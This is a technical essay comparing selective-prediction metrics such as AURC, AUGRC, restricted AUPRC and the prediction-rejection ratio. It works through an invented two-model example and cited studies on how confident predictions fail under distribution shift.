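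Subtraction doesn't fully separate ranking from accuracy. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate $e$ on average, so its excess is $-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$. That is 0.05 for a model with 5% errors and 0.31 for one with 40% errors, although both rankings are random. Dividing a model's excess by that of a random ranking gives a scale on which 0 is perfect and 1 is random. On this scale, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.52. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports a relative AURC with random rejection as its baseline.

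AURC handles tied confidences better than average precision does. *ShiftGuard* assigns each tied group the average risk it would have under a random order. If a model gives every input the same confidence, its AURC then equals its overall error rate, without the upward bias that a random order gives restricted AUPRC.

### AUGRC and the case against AURC

Traub and colleagues object to averaging selective risk at all. Selective risk is the right number for a patient whose scan the model has already accepted, since it gives the chance that this accepted diagnosis is wrong. A benchmark that covers all thresholds, they argue, should instead measure the chance that any incoming case becomes a silent failure, meaning an error that the model accepts. They call this the generalized risk. It is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, $c\,R(c)$, and AUGRC is the area under its curve:

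$$\text{AUGRC}=\int_0^1c\,R(c)\,dc$$

It ranges from 0 to 1/2, and lower is better. Traub and colleagues also derive a closed form:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

AUROC here treats correct predictions as the positives. The first term is the penalty for ranking errors above correct predictions, and the second is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking. For two inputs drawn at random, AUGRC is half the probability that the model either gets both wrong or gets only one wrong and is more confident on that one.

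AUROC is 0.625 for model A and 0.875 for model B, so the closed form gives AUGRC values of 0.17 and 0.11. Averaging the generalized risk over the 20 positions gives 0.18 and 0.12. The 0.01 difference comes from the small test set and shrinks as the set grows. Either way, AUGRC favors B by a much wider margin than AURC does.

The margin widens because of model B's one confident mistake. An error at rank $j$ raises the selective risk at every position $k \ge j$ by $1/k$, so an error at the top raises the first few risks the most. B's error at rank 1 accounts for 0.180 of its AURC of 0.258. The same error raises the generalized risk by only 1/20 at each position and accounts for 0.05 of B's AUGRC of 0.12. Traub and colleagues consider AURC's weighting excessive. They require that a measure improve whenever either accuracy or AUROC improves while the other stays fixed. AUGRC satisfies this requirement,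 but AURC can violate it.

They found a violation on CIFAR-10, where they compared two confidence scores from differently trained networks. The Deep Gamblers reservation score had better accuracy and AUROC, but AURC ranked the other score higher because four of the reservation score's 446 errors were among the most confident 27% of images. The most confidently misclassified images were ambiguous or wrongly labeled, so AURC partly measured how the models handled mistakes in the test set.

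Their larger benchmark compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best-ranked scores on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, the reservation score rose from eighth place to third. The rankings under each measure were stable when they resampled each test set 500 times, so noise in the test data is unlikely to explain the changes.

However, the benchmark overstates the effect of the measures themselves, because Traub and colleagues used each measure to choose some of the training settings as well as to grade the results. On the BREEDS dataset, for example, one score ranked seventh under AURC and second under AUGRC. When they chose the settings by AUGRC for both rankings, the same score ranked first under AURC and second under AUGRC. The rise from eighth to third on CIFAR-10 appears in both versions.

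AUGRC also adds little when comparing confidence scores for a single classifier. Accuracy is then fixed, so the closed form makes AUGRC a linear function of AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, confirms the formula on its own runs to within 0.00001. It reports AUROC instead because AUGRC would always pick the same winner. In one of its comparisons, one score had the better whole-curve result, while the other was better by 8.2 percentage points at a 10% operating point, although there was too little data to establish either difference.

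### Restricted AUPRC weights early errors even more

If AURC puts too much weight on confident errors, restricted AUPRC ought to be worse. An error at rank $j$ lowers the recorded precision at every correct prediction between $j$ and the stopping point. The total cost to the score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\substack{k\le K\\ n_k>j}}\frac{1}{n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is again the rank of the $k$-th correct prediction and $K$ the number to find. In AURC, the same error costs $\frac1N\sum_{k\ge j}\frac1k$. Both sums contain reciprocals of ranks, but restricted AUPRC divides by $K$, which is much smaller than $N$. Model B's top error costs it 0.36 in restricted AUPRC, twice its cost in AURC, and that is the whole of B's shortfall from a perfect score.

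For large test sets, an error's weight is a simple function of the coverage $c$ at which it occurs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem et al., 2025) proves that AURC is an average of errors with weight $-\ln c$, which averages 1 over all inputs. In AUGRC, the weight is proportional to $1-c$. In restricted AUPRC, if errors are rare up to the coverage limit $c_\rho$, the weight is about $\ln(c_\rho/c)/c_\rho$ up to that limit and zero beyond it. The table gives the weights for a model with 60% accuracy and $\rho=0.25$, which puts the limit at 15% coverage. All three sets of weights are scaled to average 1.

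| Position of the error in the ranking | AUGRC | AURC | Restricted AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 2.0 | 4.6 | 18.1 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Restricted AUPRC gives errors in roughly the top 11% more weight than AURC does, errors between 11% and 15% less weight, and later errors no weight. Full AUPRC has a milder form of the same tendency. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider swapping a positive with the negative ranked immediately above it. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is ranked, but it raises AUPRC more when the pair's scores are higher.

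Models A and B have the same accuracy and B has the higher AUROC, so by Traub and colleagues' standard B must score better. AURC and AUGRC both rank B higher, but restricted AUPRC does not. AURC also fails this requirement in some cases, but restricted AUPRC fails it more easily.

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. The requirement is based on AUROC being the right measure of a ranking, which makes sense for a general benchmark whose users might set any threshold. But a system that acts only on its top 15% of predictions gains nothing from a better order among the other 85%, and model B's entire advantage is in that 85%. Traub and colleagues themselves suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some range of risk or coverage is irrelevant.

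Their complaint about fragility is harder to answer. With the reservation score on CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 95.5%, so a recall limit of 0.25 would reach about 24% coverage. The score would depend on at most four errors, some of which might be labeling mistakes. A partial AUGRC would also depend on those few errors, but less on their exact order. For example, when model B's generalized risk is averaged over its first four predictions, an error at rank 1 counts twice as much as one at rank 3. In restricted AUPRC at $\rho=0.25$, it counts more than four times as much.

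All of these measures treat every error as equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) proves that two systems with the same sequence of right and wrong answers get the same AURC, even if one system's errors are far more harmful. The proof covers any measure that depends only on that sequence, including restricted AUPRC when positives are correct predictions. Suppose one system gets an algebra exercise right and a medication dosage wrong, and a second system does the reverse. Both rank the exercise above the dosage. The first system has the better AURC because its error comes later in the ranking, but the second scores better on a measure that accounts for harm if the dosage error is harmful enough.

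### The prediction-rejection ratio and its cap

Research on language models often uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which Agnimo and colleagues report. A random ordering of the answers scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A negative value means the model is more uncertain about its good answers than its bad ones. Unlike AUPRC, PRR doesn't need answers to be either right or wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) applies it to graded measures of translation and speech-recognition quality.

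Two versions are in use, and they behave differently. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), an oracle such as a human expert supplies the correct answer for each rejected input, and the curve tracks errors over the whole dataset. Only errors in accepted predictions remain, so this curve is the generalized risk curve. Substituting the closed form for AUGRC shows that the ratio is exactly $2\times\text{AUROC}-1$ when each answer is either right or wrong.

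*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) instead averages quality over only the answers the model keeps. When answers are scored as right or wrong, this curve is the risk-coverage curve upside down, and the ratio is one minus AURC, with AURC rescaled so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

This second version often caps the rejection rate. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50%, on the grounds that rejecting more than half of all inputs is impractical. *ReDAct* (2026) uses the same cap so that excessive rejection cannot inflate the quality of what remains. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to reflect how common hallucinations are in each.

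A cap on rejection sounds like the counterpart of a limit on recall, but it removes the opposite end of the curve. In LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area*, a maximum rejection of 0.5 means that the program averages quality only over the larger sets of accepted answers, from full coverage down to about half. How good the top 10% or 20% would be on their own has no effect on the score. The results for models A and B are as follows:

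| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| PRR, oracle answers rejected inputs | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| PRR, accepted answers only, no cap | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| PRR, accepted answers only, up to 50% rejected | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| PRR, accepted answers only, up to 30% rejected | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Restricted AUPRC, $\rho=0.25$ | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With a 30% cap, model B gets a perfect score despite its confident mistake, because even a perfect ranking would accept as many errors at coverages of 70% and above. Model A gets almost no credit for making no errors among its most confident predictions.

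Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, argue that performance at very low coverage doesn't matter in real applications. They therefore compute excess AURC only from the coverage equal to the model's accuracy up to full coverage. This restriction can hide differences at the confident end of the curve. In their ImageNet results, the networks ViT and ConvNext had nearly the same accuracy (83.3% and 83.5%) and nearly the same restricted excess area (0.0065 and 0.0064). Over the full curve, however, ViT's excess area was 0.025 and ConvNext's was 0.042, so ViT made far fewer errors among its more confident predictions.

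In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) also exclude the confident region, in their case from a loss function for training calibrated models. They say the order among high-confidence examples is mostly not very meaningful. Excluding this region is reasonable when the goal is to calibrate uncertain predictions, or when a system must answer most of its inputs. But when a system answers only a few, the exclusion discards the predictions the system would use.

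## Why score only the most confident predictions when errors are costly?

How many inputs a system should answer depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. If a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as 100 unnecessary referrals to a radiologist, the system should answer only when it is almost certainly right. Nobody acts on its guesses about the other inputs, so the quality of those guesses doesn't matter. This argument for restricted AUPRC assumes that a system answers only a few inputs when errors are much worse than abstentions, which isn't always true.

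### Chow's rule

Let an abstention cost 1, an error cost $x$, and a correct prediction cost nothing. If a prediction has probability $p_e$ of being wrong, answering has an expected cost of $x\,p_e$ and abstaining has a cost of 1. The system should therefore answer when

$$p_e<\frac{1}{x}$$

This is Chow's rule, the optimum rejection rule from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. At $x=2$, the system answers whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. At $x=10$, it answers only when its probability of being right is above 90%, and at $x=100$, only when that probability is above 99%.

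*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the same rule in the instructions of language-model tests. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than $t$ confident. With $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points. It then scores ten points less than a correct answer, while an abstention scores one point less, so $x=10$. Ordinary accuracy grading has $x=1$, so a guess never scores lower than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper surveys use right-or-wrong grading as their main metric. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how such grading rewards unwarranted guessing.

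Chow's rule applies to each prediction separately, so the error rate among accepted predictions is below $1/x$. Suppose half of them have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other half 9%. All of them pass at $x=10$, but the selective risk is only 5%. Capping the selective risk at 10% is laxer, because it allows some predictions with more than a 10% chance of being wrong if safer ones bring the average down. Still, a cap on risk can be easier to state than how bad an error is relative to an abstention. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and abstentions may be measured in different units, and it isn't obvious how many hours of a radiologist's time equal one missed pneumonia.

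The rule also needs the true probability of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Restricted AUPRC can't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model reports 99% confidence for predictions that are right 90% of the time, a user with $x=50$ will accept far too many of them, no matter how good the ranking is.

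Raising $x$ shrinks the set of accepted predictions by an amount that depends on the model. Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network kept its error rate below 1% while classifying 78.6% of the images, which is a recall of about 0.83. A recall limit of 0.25 would cover less than a third of its correct answers. The case for scoring only the most confident predictions is strongest on hard tasks, where few predictions are safe enough to use.

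Distribution shift can make an easy task hard in this sense. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, study a learner that sees labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs, and that pays 1 for an error and $\alpha$ for an abstention, so $\alpha=1/x$. It abstains so as to minimize its worst possible loss over all the classifiers that fit the training data. For two classes and noise-free labels, its expected cost per test input is at most

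$$\alpha\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}$$

Here $\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}$ measures how little the training and test distributions overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of training examples is $n$, and $d$ measures the complexity of the family of classifiers. If 10% of test inputs come from a region that the training data missed and the rest look like the training data, the first term is $0.1\alpha$. At $x=20$ that is 0.005 per input. The same region could raise the average loss of a classifier that always answers by as much as 0.1, if the classifier gets everything there wrong.

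### Models A and B at different costs

The earlier example shows the benefits and drawbacks of scoring only the most confident predictions. Suppose a user of model A or model B decides how many of the 20 predictions to accept after seeing which are correct, so each model gets its best possible threshold. The total cost is $x$ for each accepted error plus 1 for each abstention.

Model A's first four predictions are correct, so accepting them and abstaining on the other sixteen gives a total penalty of 16. Accepting more predictions adds one error for every additional correct answer, which lowers the penalty only if $x$ is below 2. Model B does best by accepting thirteen predictions, including one error, for a penalty of $x+7$. Once $x$ passes 13, abstaining on everything gives a lower penalty of 20, because model B's first prediction is wrong and any threshold that accepts its correct predictions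 also accepts that error.

| Cost of an error, in abstentions | Best cost of A | Best cost of B | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 9 | B |
| 5 | 16 | 12 | B |
| 9 | 16 | 16 | tie |
| 12 | 16 | 19 | A |
| 20 | 16 | 20 | A |

A is the better model only when an error is more than nine times as bad as an abstention ($x > 9$), which means the user needs to be at least 89% sure. Restricted AUPRC at $\rho=0.25$ ranks A higher, which is right for these users but wrong for those with an $x$ between 1 and 9. Full AUPRC, AURC and AUGRC all rank B higher, which is right for the second group and wrong for the first.

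Adjusting $\rho$ to the user's costs doesn't solve this. A user with $x=5$ should choose B, but A has the higher restricted AUPRC until $\rho$ reaches 11/12. More fundamentally, the best recall for a given cost depends on the model. At $x=10$, the best recall is 0.33 for model A and 1.00 for model B. At $x=14$, model B's best recall falls to zero.

Restricted AUPRC also rewards improvements at the top of the list that many users don't need. The score rises sharply if B's first error moves from rank 1 to rank 3, but at $x=5$ the user still accepts thirteen predictions, one of them wrong, for a total penalty of 12. The move helps only when $x$ exceeds 11, because the user can then stop after two correct predictions, for a total penalty of 18. Averaging over the top of the list is useful when users know that errors carry a high penalty but don't yet know how strict the threshold will be. Once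 the threshold is settled, precision and coverage at that threshold are enough.

### Averages that hide the confident end

Models A and B are invented, but real models can differ in the same way. In *Investigating the Failure Modes of the AUC metric and Exploring Alternatives*, Mishra, Arunkumar and Baral (2022) tested ten text classifiers, from simple word counts to large pretrained language models. They trained each on long amateur film reviews from IMDb, then tested it on more of these and on SST-2, a set of short reviews by professional critics. The "AUC" in their title is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which equals one minus AURC.

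On the professional reviews, BERT-Base had a higher AUC than BERT-Large but was less accurate at low coverage. Mishra and colleagues argue that BERT-Large is therefore the better choice for safety-critical uses, where few errors are acceptable. This comparison covers only one pair of models on one dataset, so it shows that AUC and low-coverage accuracy can favor different models, but not that this is common.

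They also object to two other features that AUC can hide. For all ten models, accuracy sometimes rose as coverage grew, especially at low coverage, which means some wrong answers had higher confidence than many right ones. The large language models also gave nearly every answer very high confidence, so their curves had a long flat stretch where it was hard to pick a threshold.

Mishra and colleagues propose three replacements. The main one, DiSCA, is

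$$\text{DiSCA}=\frac{w_1}{a}+\frac{w_2}{b}-w_3F$$

where $a$ is the confidence at which the first error appears, $b$ is the confidence at which accuracy falls to the lowest level the user can tolerate, and $F$ penalizes rises in accuracy, with more weight on early ones. The weights sum to 1. DiDMA adds a term for low energy use, since rescue workers might run the model on a phone, and NiDMA adds the DiSCA score on shifted data. With equal weights, BERT-Base ranked first on the IMDb reviews and RoBERTa-Large, a newer and larger model, ranked sixth. On the professional reviews, a simple average of word vectors came first. One of the older neural networks fell from second place to last.

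These rankings are weaker evidence than the BERT comparison. DiSCA uses the values of the confidence scores rather than their order, so squaring every score would raise $1/a$ and $1/b$ without changing which predictions are accepted. Its first term also depends on a single prediction, the most confident error, which makes DiSCA more fragile than restricted AUPRC.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It tests whether language models are better at flagging unsafe text, and answers that a source document doesn't support, when they write out their reasoning before deciding. False alarms are a serious problem in both tasks because they block legitimate requests or trigger needless rewriting. So besides accuracy, the paper reports recall with the threshold set to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%.

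Reasoning usually raised accuracy but lowered recall at the 1% limit. A version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to detect unsafe text caught 40.0% of it at that limit when it answered directly, but only 13.8% when it reasoned first. At its default threshold, the reasoning version had 80.6% accuracy and 76.9% recall, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe texts. If 1% of texts were unsafe, fewer than one in twenty of the texts it flagged would be unsafe.

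The results for Qwen2.5-32B, which had no extra training for the task, show most clearly how a whole-curve area can hide the difference. The figures are averages over nine safety datasets:

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 44.9% | 54.4% |
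| Recall at 5% false positives | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Recall at 15% false positives | 78.1% | 78.1% |

Accuracy and AUROC both slightly favor reasoning. At 1% false positives, the model without reasoning catches half as much again.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned model's probabilities fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many for wrong predictions, whereas they were more moderate without it. To see how the probabilities changed during reasoning, the researchers stopped the model after each word and recorded its current probability. In one example, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. A strict threshold cannot separate mistakes like this from correct answers.

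Chegini and colleagues also compared two confidence scores for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the probability of the answer word and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 that the model outputs. The two scores ranked examples similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8. Without reasoning, though, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 30.6% with the word probability and 10.0% with the rating, and the rating's recall was zero on five of the nine datasets. They suggest that the ratings are too coarse for a strict threshold.

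One exception to the pattern is CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, at the same 1% limit. The model made few false alarms on this dataset to begin with. Averaging the scores from both modes caught 79.2%. These filters also don't abstain, because they let through any message that scores below the threshold. The results support measuring the end of the curve that a system uses, but they aren't a test of restricted AUPRC itself.

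Newer models can also be better at solving problems but worse at declining questions they shouldn't answer. Lei and colleagues tested 20 of them on a set of questions, half of which have no valid answer, with a different penalty for each error. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But it declined only 62% of the unanswerable ones, while Gemini declined 92%. GPT's overall utility was also lower, at 0.73 compared with Gemini's 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning raised accuracy in all four models that they tested with and without it, but it also made all four decline fewer of the questions they should have declined. Utility rose clearly in one model, fell clearly in another and barely changed in the other two.

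### When abstaining is dangerous

Chow's rule assumes that each abstention carries a fixed penalty. *Learning with Rejection* gives typical sources of this penalty, such as running more medical tests or passing a phone call to a human agent. The penalty stays fixed only while the tests and agents are available.

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Stanford CIS, a center for technology law and policy, noted that some stalled taxis were blocking others. Axios' *Power outage shows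 the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of stalled cars blocking the way during an earthquake or a fire.

Asking for confirmation is a form of abstention, and in the blackout the cars all asked at once. Distribution shift tends to cause many abstentions at the same time, because whatever makes one input unfamiliar makes many others unfamiliar too. The requests then form a queue, and the thousandth takes much longer to be answered than the first.

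A defender of the cost argument can reply that the price of abstaining belongs in the calculation. Lei and colleagues do this by giving a correct answer a value of 1, an error a cost of $L$ and an unnecessary refusal a cost of $C_R$. On an answerable question, the model should then answer when its probability of being right is at least

$$\frac{L-C_R}{1+L}$$

With $L=9$ and no penalty for refusing, the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. A refusal penalty of 2 lowers it to 70%, and if the penalty is the same for a refusal as for an error, the model should always answer. They show that a fixed penalty per refusal is equivalent to a shared budget for handling refused questions, so the penalty should rise when staff are scarce.

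This keeps Chow's rule usable but doesn't fix restricted AUPRC. When abstaining becomes harmful, the best confidence threshold drops far enough to include predictions beyond the recall limit, which the score leaves out. A model chosen for its excellent top 15% may then have to answer nearly everything. A restricted score is therefore a poor basis for choosing between models when the human fallback can fail.

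### Is the recall limit arbitrary?

The definition of restricted AUPRC does not specify $\rho$, and the choice of range can determine which method scores best. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compared three measures of uncertainty on 14 combinations of dataset and model. When selective risk was averaged over coverages from 50% to 100%, entropy was best in 11 cases and standard deviation in two. Over coverages from 90% to 100%, entropy was best in nine and standard deviation in five.

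*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) re-examined a claim that language models' answers are more trustworthy when their uncertainty falls steadily as they reason. The original work hadn't made clear whether its AURC covered the whole curve or stopped at 73.7% coverage, so the reproduction computed both. Overall, the signal did not beat all the low-compute alternatives on either measure. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, however, it did beat them all, but only when the curve stopped at 73.7%. Choosing the coverage limit after seeing the results can therefore sometimes change the conclusion.

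Averaging over the whole curve still involves choosing which coverages count, and AURC includes some that no user would consider. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can have a good area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet miss more critical cases at 80%, where the system runs. For penalties on wrong answers, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that even arbitrary or random thresholds allow objective grading if the instructions state them. A recall limit can be defended the same way if researchers fix it before they see the results, and the defense is stronger if the limit comes from the intended use.

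### One measure for many users

Someone developing a new confidence score usually doesn't know who will use it, which is a reason to prefer a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUGRC. Traub and colleagues compare judging a method at a single threshold to judging an ordinary classifier by its recall at one false positive rate, which can be highly misleading about the classifier's general ability.

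Models A and B illustrate this. If users' error costs are spread evenly between $x=1$ and $x=10$, the average best cost is 15.6 for A and 12.5 for B, so a developer who promotes A because of its restricted AUPRC gives most users the worse model. If the error costs are spread evenly from 1 to 20, the averages are 15.8 and 16.2, and A is slightly better. AUGRC ranks B first in both cases because it averages over coverages, not error costs. A measure for many users therefore still needs an assumption about how their error costs are distributed.

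*Why Language Models Hallucinate* likewise argues that when a test penalizes errors without stating the threshold, no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right. If the test states the threshold, one model could be best for every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. Training doesn't automatically produce such a model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) observes that methods which reward correct answers and penalize errors give the model one fixed tolerance for risk. In an earlier attempt, models trained on confidence targets stated in the prompt did not behave differently for different targets. The 2026 paper's method trains the model to adjust its decisions to the stated target, so one model could serve both a user for whom an error is as bad as 20 abstentions and a user for whom it is as bad as two.

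## How reliable are confident predictions after a shift?

After a shift, a model's confident predictions are usually still more accurate than its other predictions, but they can be far less accurate than they were before. How much accuracy they lose depends on the kind of shift and on the confidence score. Most experiments summarize the whole risk-coverage curve, which can hide a sharp drop in accuracy among the few predictions a cautious system would act on. None of the studies below reports restricted AUPRC, but one reports a similar measure, selective risk averaged over only the most confident 10% of predictions.

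### Early results

Kamath and colleagues trained the language model BERT to answer questions by marking the answer in a passage. All the training questions came from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia. The test was half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other datasets, which included news stories and quiz-show trivia. BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

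When the confidence score was the probability of the chosen answer, BERT could answer 48% of the mixed questions at 80% accuracy, or 21% at 90%. A perfect ranking would have reached 75% and 67%. Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller model to predict whether BERT was right, using the lengths of the passage and the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities as inputs. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and from one of the five datasets that was not used in the test. Coverage rose to 56% at 80% accuracy and to 29% at 90%.

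The 90% figures come from fairly near the confident end of the curve. BERT was right on about 60% of the mixed questions, so answering 21% of them at 90% accuracy gives a recall of 0.21 × 0.9 / 0.6, or about 0.32. The second model raised the recall to 0.44.

Some confident predictions were marked wrong even though they were essentially right. Kamath and colleagues read samples of the confident errors. When the unfamiliar questions were trivia, 62% of the sampled errors were either acceptable answers that the dataset didn't list or answers that included slightly too much or too little text. The share was 34% for a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. A measure of the most confident predictions therefore reflects faults in the answer key as well as faults in the model.

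In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues published FD-Shifts, a benchmark that compares confidence scores for image classifiers under several kinds of shift. Plain maximum softmax probability did best overall as measured by AURC, which covers the whole risk-coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot cite this result as their reason for using maximum softmax probability as a baseline.

### How confident errors arise

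A model computes its confidence from patterns that correlated with the correct label in training. If a pattern no longer correlates with the label after a shift, the model still assigns the same high confidence, but the prediction is wrong.

Suppose half the patients at a hospital have pneumonia, and a detector relies on two cues. The first, whether the lung has a cloudy area, gives the right diagnosis for 80% of patients. The second, whether the image has a mark left by a portable scanner, gives the right diagnosis for 95%, because this hospital uses portable scanners mostly for its sickest patients. The two cues' errors are independent. At a second hospital, staff use portable scanners on patients at random, so the second cue is right only half the time.

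| | Confidence | Accuracy, first hospital | Accuracy, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 98.7% | 98.7% (77% of patients) | 80% (50% of patients) |
| Cues disagree | 82.6% | 82.6% (23% of patients) | 20% (50% of patients) |

When the cues disagree, the detector follows the mark, which was the better cue in training. At the second hospital, this makes it wrong four times out of five. When the cues agree there, it is still 98.7% confident but wrong for one patient in five. The error rate among predictions above 95% confidence therefore rises about fifteenfold.

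The ranking is no worse than before, with an AUROC of 0.80 at both hospitals when correct predictions are the positives. But restricted AUPRC at $\rho=0.25$, counting tied predictions together, falls from 0.99 to 0.80. A measure of ranking alone would miss this drop, which is the change that matters to a cautious user. The hospital can't tell from any single image that the mark has lost its meaning. It could notice without labels that the cues agree less often, but it would need labeled cases to learn how many confident predictions are wrong.

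The cues that real networks use are hidden, and the experiments here measure only the resulting errors. Those errors do fit this explanation. BERT was less confident on unfamiliar questions than on SQuAD questions, but it was still overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right on about 80% of SQuAD questions and about 45% of unfamiliar ones.

A classifier can also make a confident error when an input changes so much that it resembles a typical member of the wrong class. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points, one for each class, and a classifier that separates them with straight lines. When they moved every point by a small random amount, most of the misclassified points lay close to a boundary, where the logit margin correctly gives them low confidence. A few had moved deep into another cluster, where the margin gives them high confidence.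 After much larger movements, the clusters were thoroughly mixed, and the margin lost its advantage over softmax confidence at high coverage. Liang and colleagues consider this case less worrying because people are unlikely to deploy such an inaccurate classifier.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) reports a similar result for Android apps. A method called CADE flags apps that lie far from the centers of the known classes, assuming that the classifier's errors occur there. In the paper's data, the errors were concentrated among apps at distances typical of the training data. New malicious apps that closely resemble harmless ones would produce this pattern, and a score based on distance gives no reason to withhold a prediction for them.

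### The most confident 10%

Liang and colleagues averaged selective risk over three coverage ranges, 0–10%, 0–50% and 0–100%. Their main classifier was EVA, a large network that classifies 88.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They started with 50,000 ordinary test photographs and added 950,000 corrupted copies, 17,256 photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's thousand classes, or both. Any prediction for a photograph outside those classes counts as wrong.

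The table gives the average selective risk, in percent, for three confidence scores. "Top 10%" is the average up to 10% coverage, and "all" is AURC.

| Test images | Logit margin, top 10% | Logit margin, all | Softmax, top 10% | Softmax, all | Neighbor distance, top 10% | Neighbor distance, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.16 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| With corrupted copies | 0.24 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
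| With unknown classes | 1.0 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| With both | 0.34 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |

When the data includes unknown classes, softmax confidence has an AURC of 12.6%, close to the logit margin's 11.7%. But among the most confident 10% of predictions, its risk is about 13 times the logit margin's and higher than its own average over the whole curve. As coverage approaches zero, its risk climbs almost to the error rate for answering everything, about 34% on this data, so a user who raised the threshold to be safer would get a higher error rate.

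Softmax confidence ranked EVA's predictions poorly even before any shift. On ordinary photographs, its average risk in the top 10% was 3.2%, compared with 0.16% for the margin. Both scores come from the same logits, so the logits contained the information needed to rank the safest predictions well, and the softmax function lost it. Corruption raised the risk in the top 10% by about half for the margin and by two fifths for softmax. Unknown classes increased the margin's risk more than sixfold.

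The last row of the table looks reassuring only because few of its images come from unknown classes. With the corrupted copies included, these classes make up 1.7% of the images, compared with 26% in the row above. A deployed system could encounter either proportion, or a higher one.

These averages give a rough idea of what restricted AUPRC would have been. Both measures average precision over the most confident predictions, but Liang and colleagues stop at a fixed coverage instead of a fixed recall, and they average over all predictions instead of only the correct ones. On the mix with unknown classes, EVA is right on 66% of the images, so a coverage of 10% at 99% precision is a recall of about 0.15. AUPRC@0.15 would therefore be about 0.99 for the margin. For softmax confidence it would be near 0.87, and probably a little higher because AUPRC leaves out the precision values at wrong predictions.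 The gap between the two scores is much too large for this difference to change which one does better.

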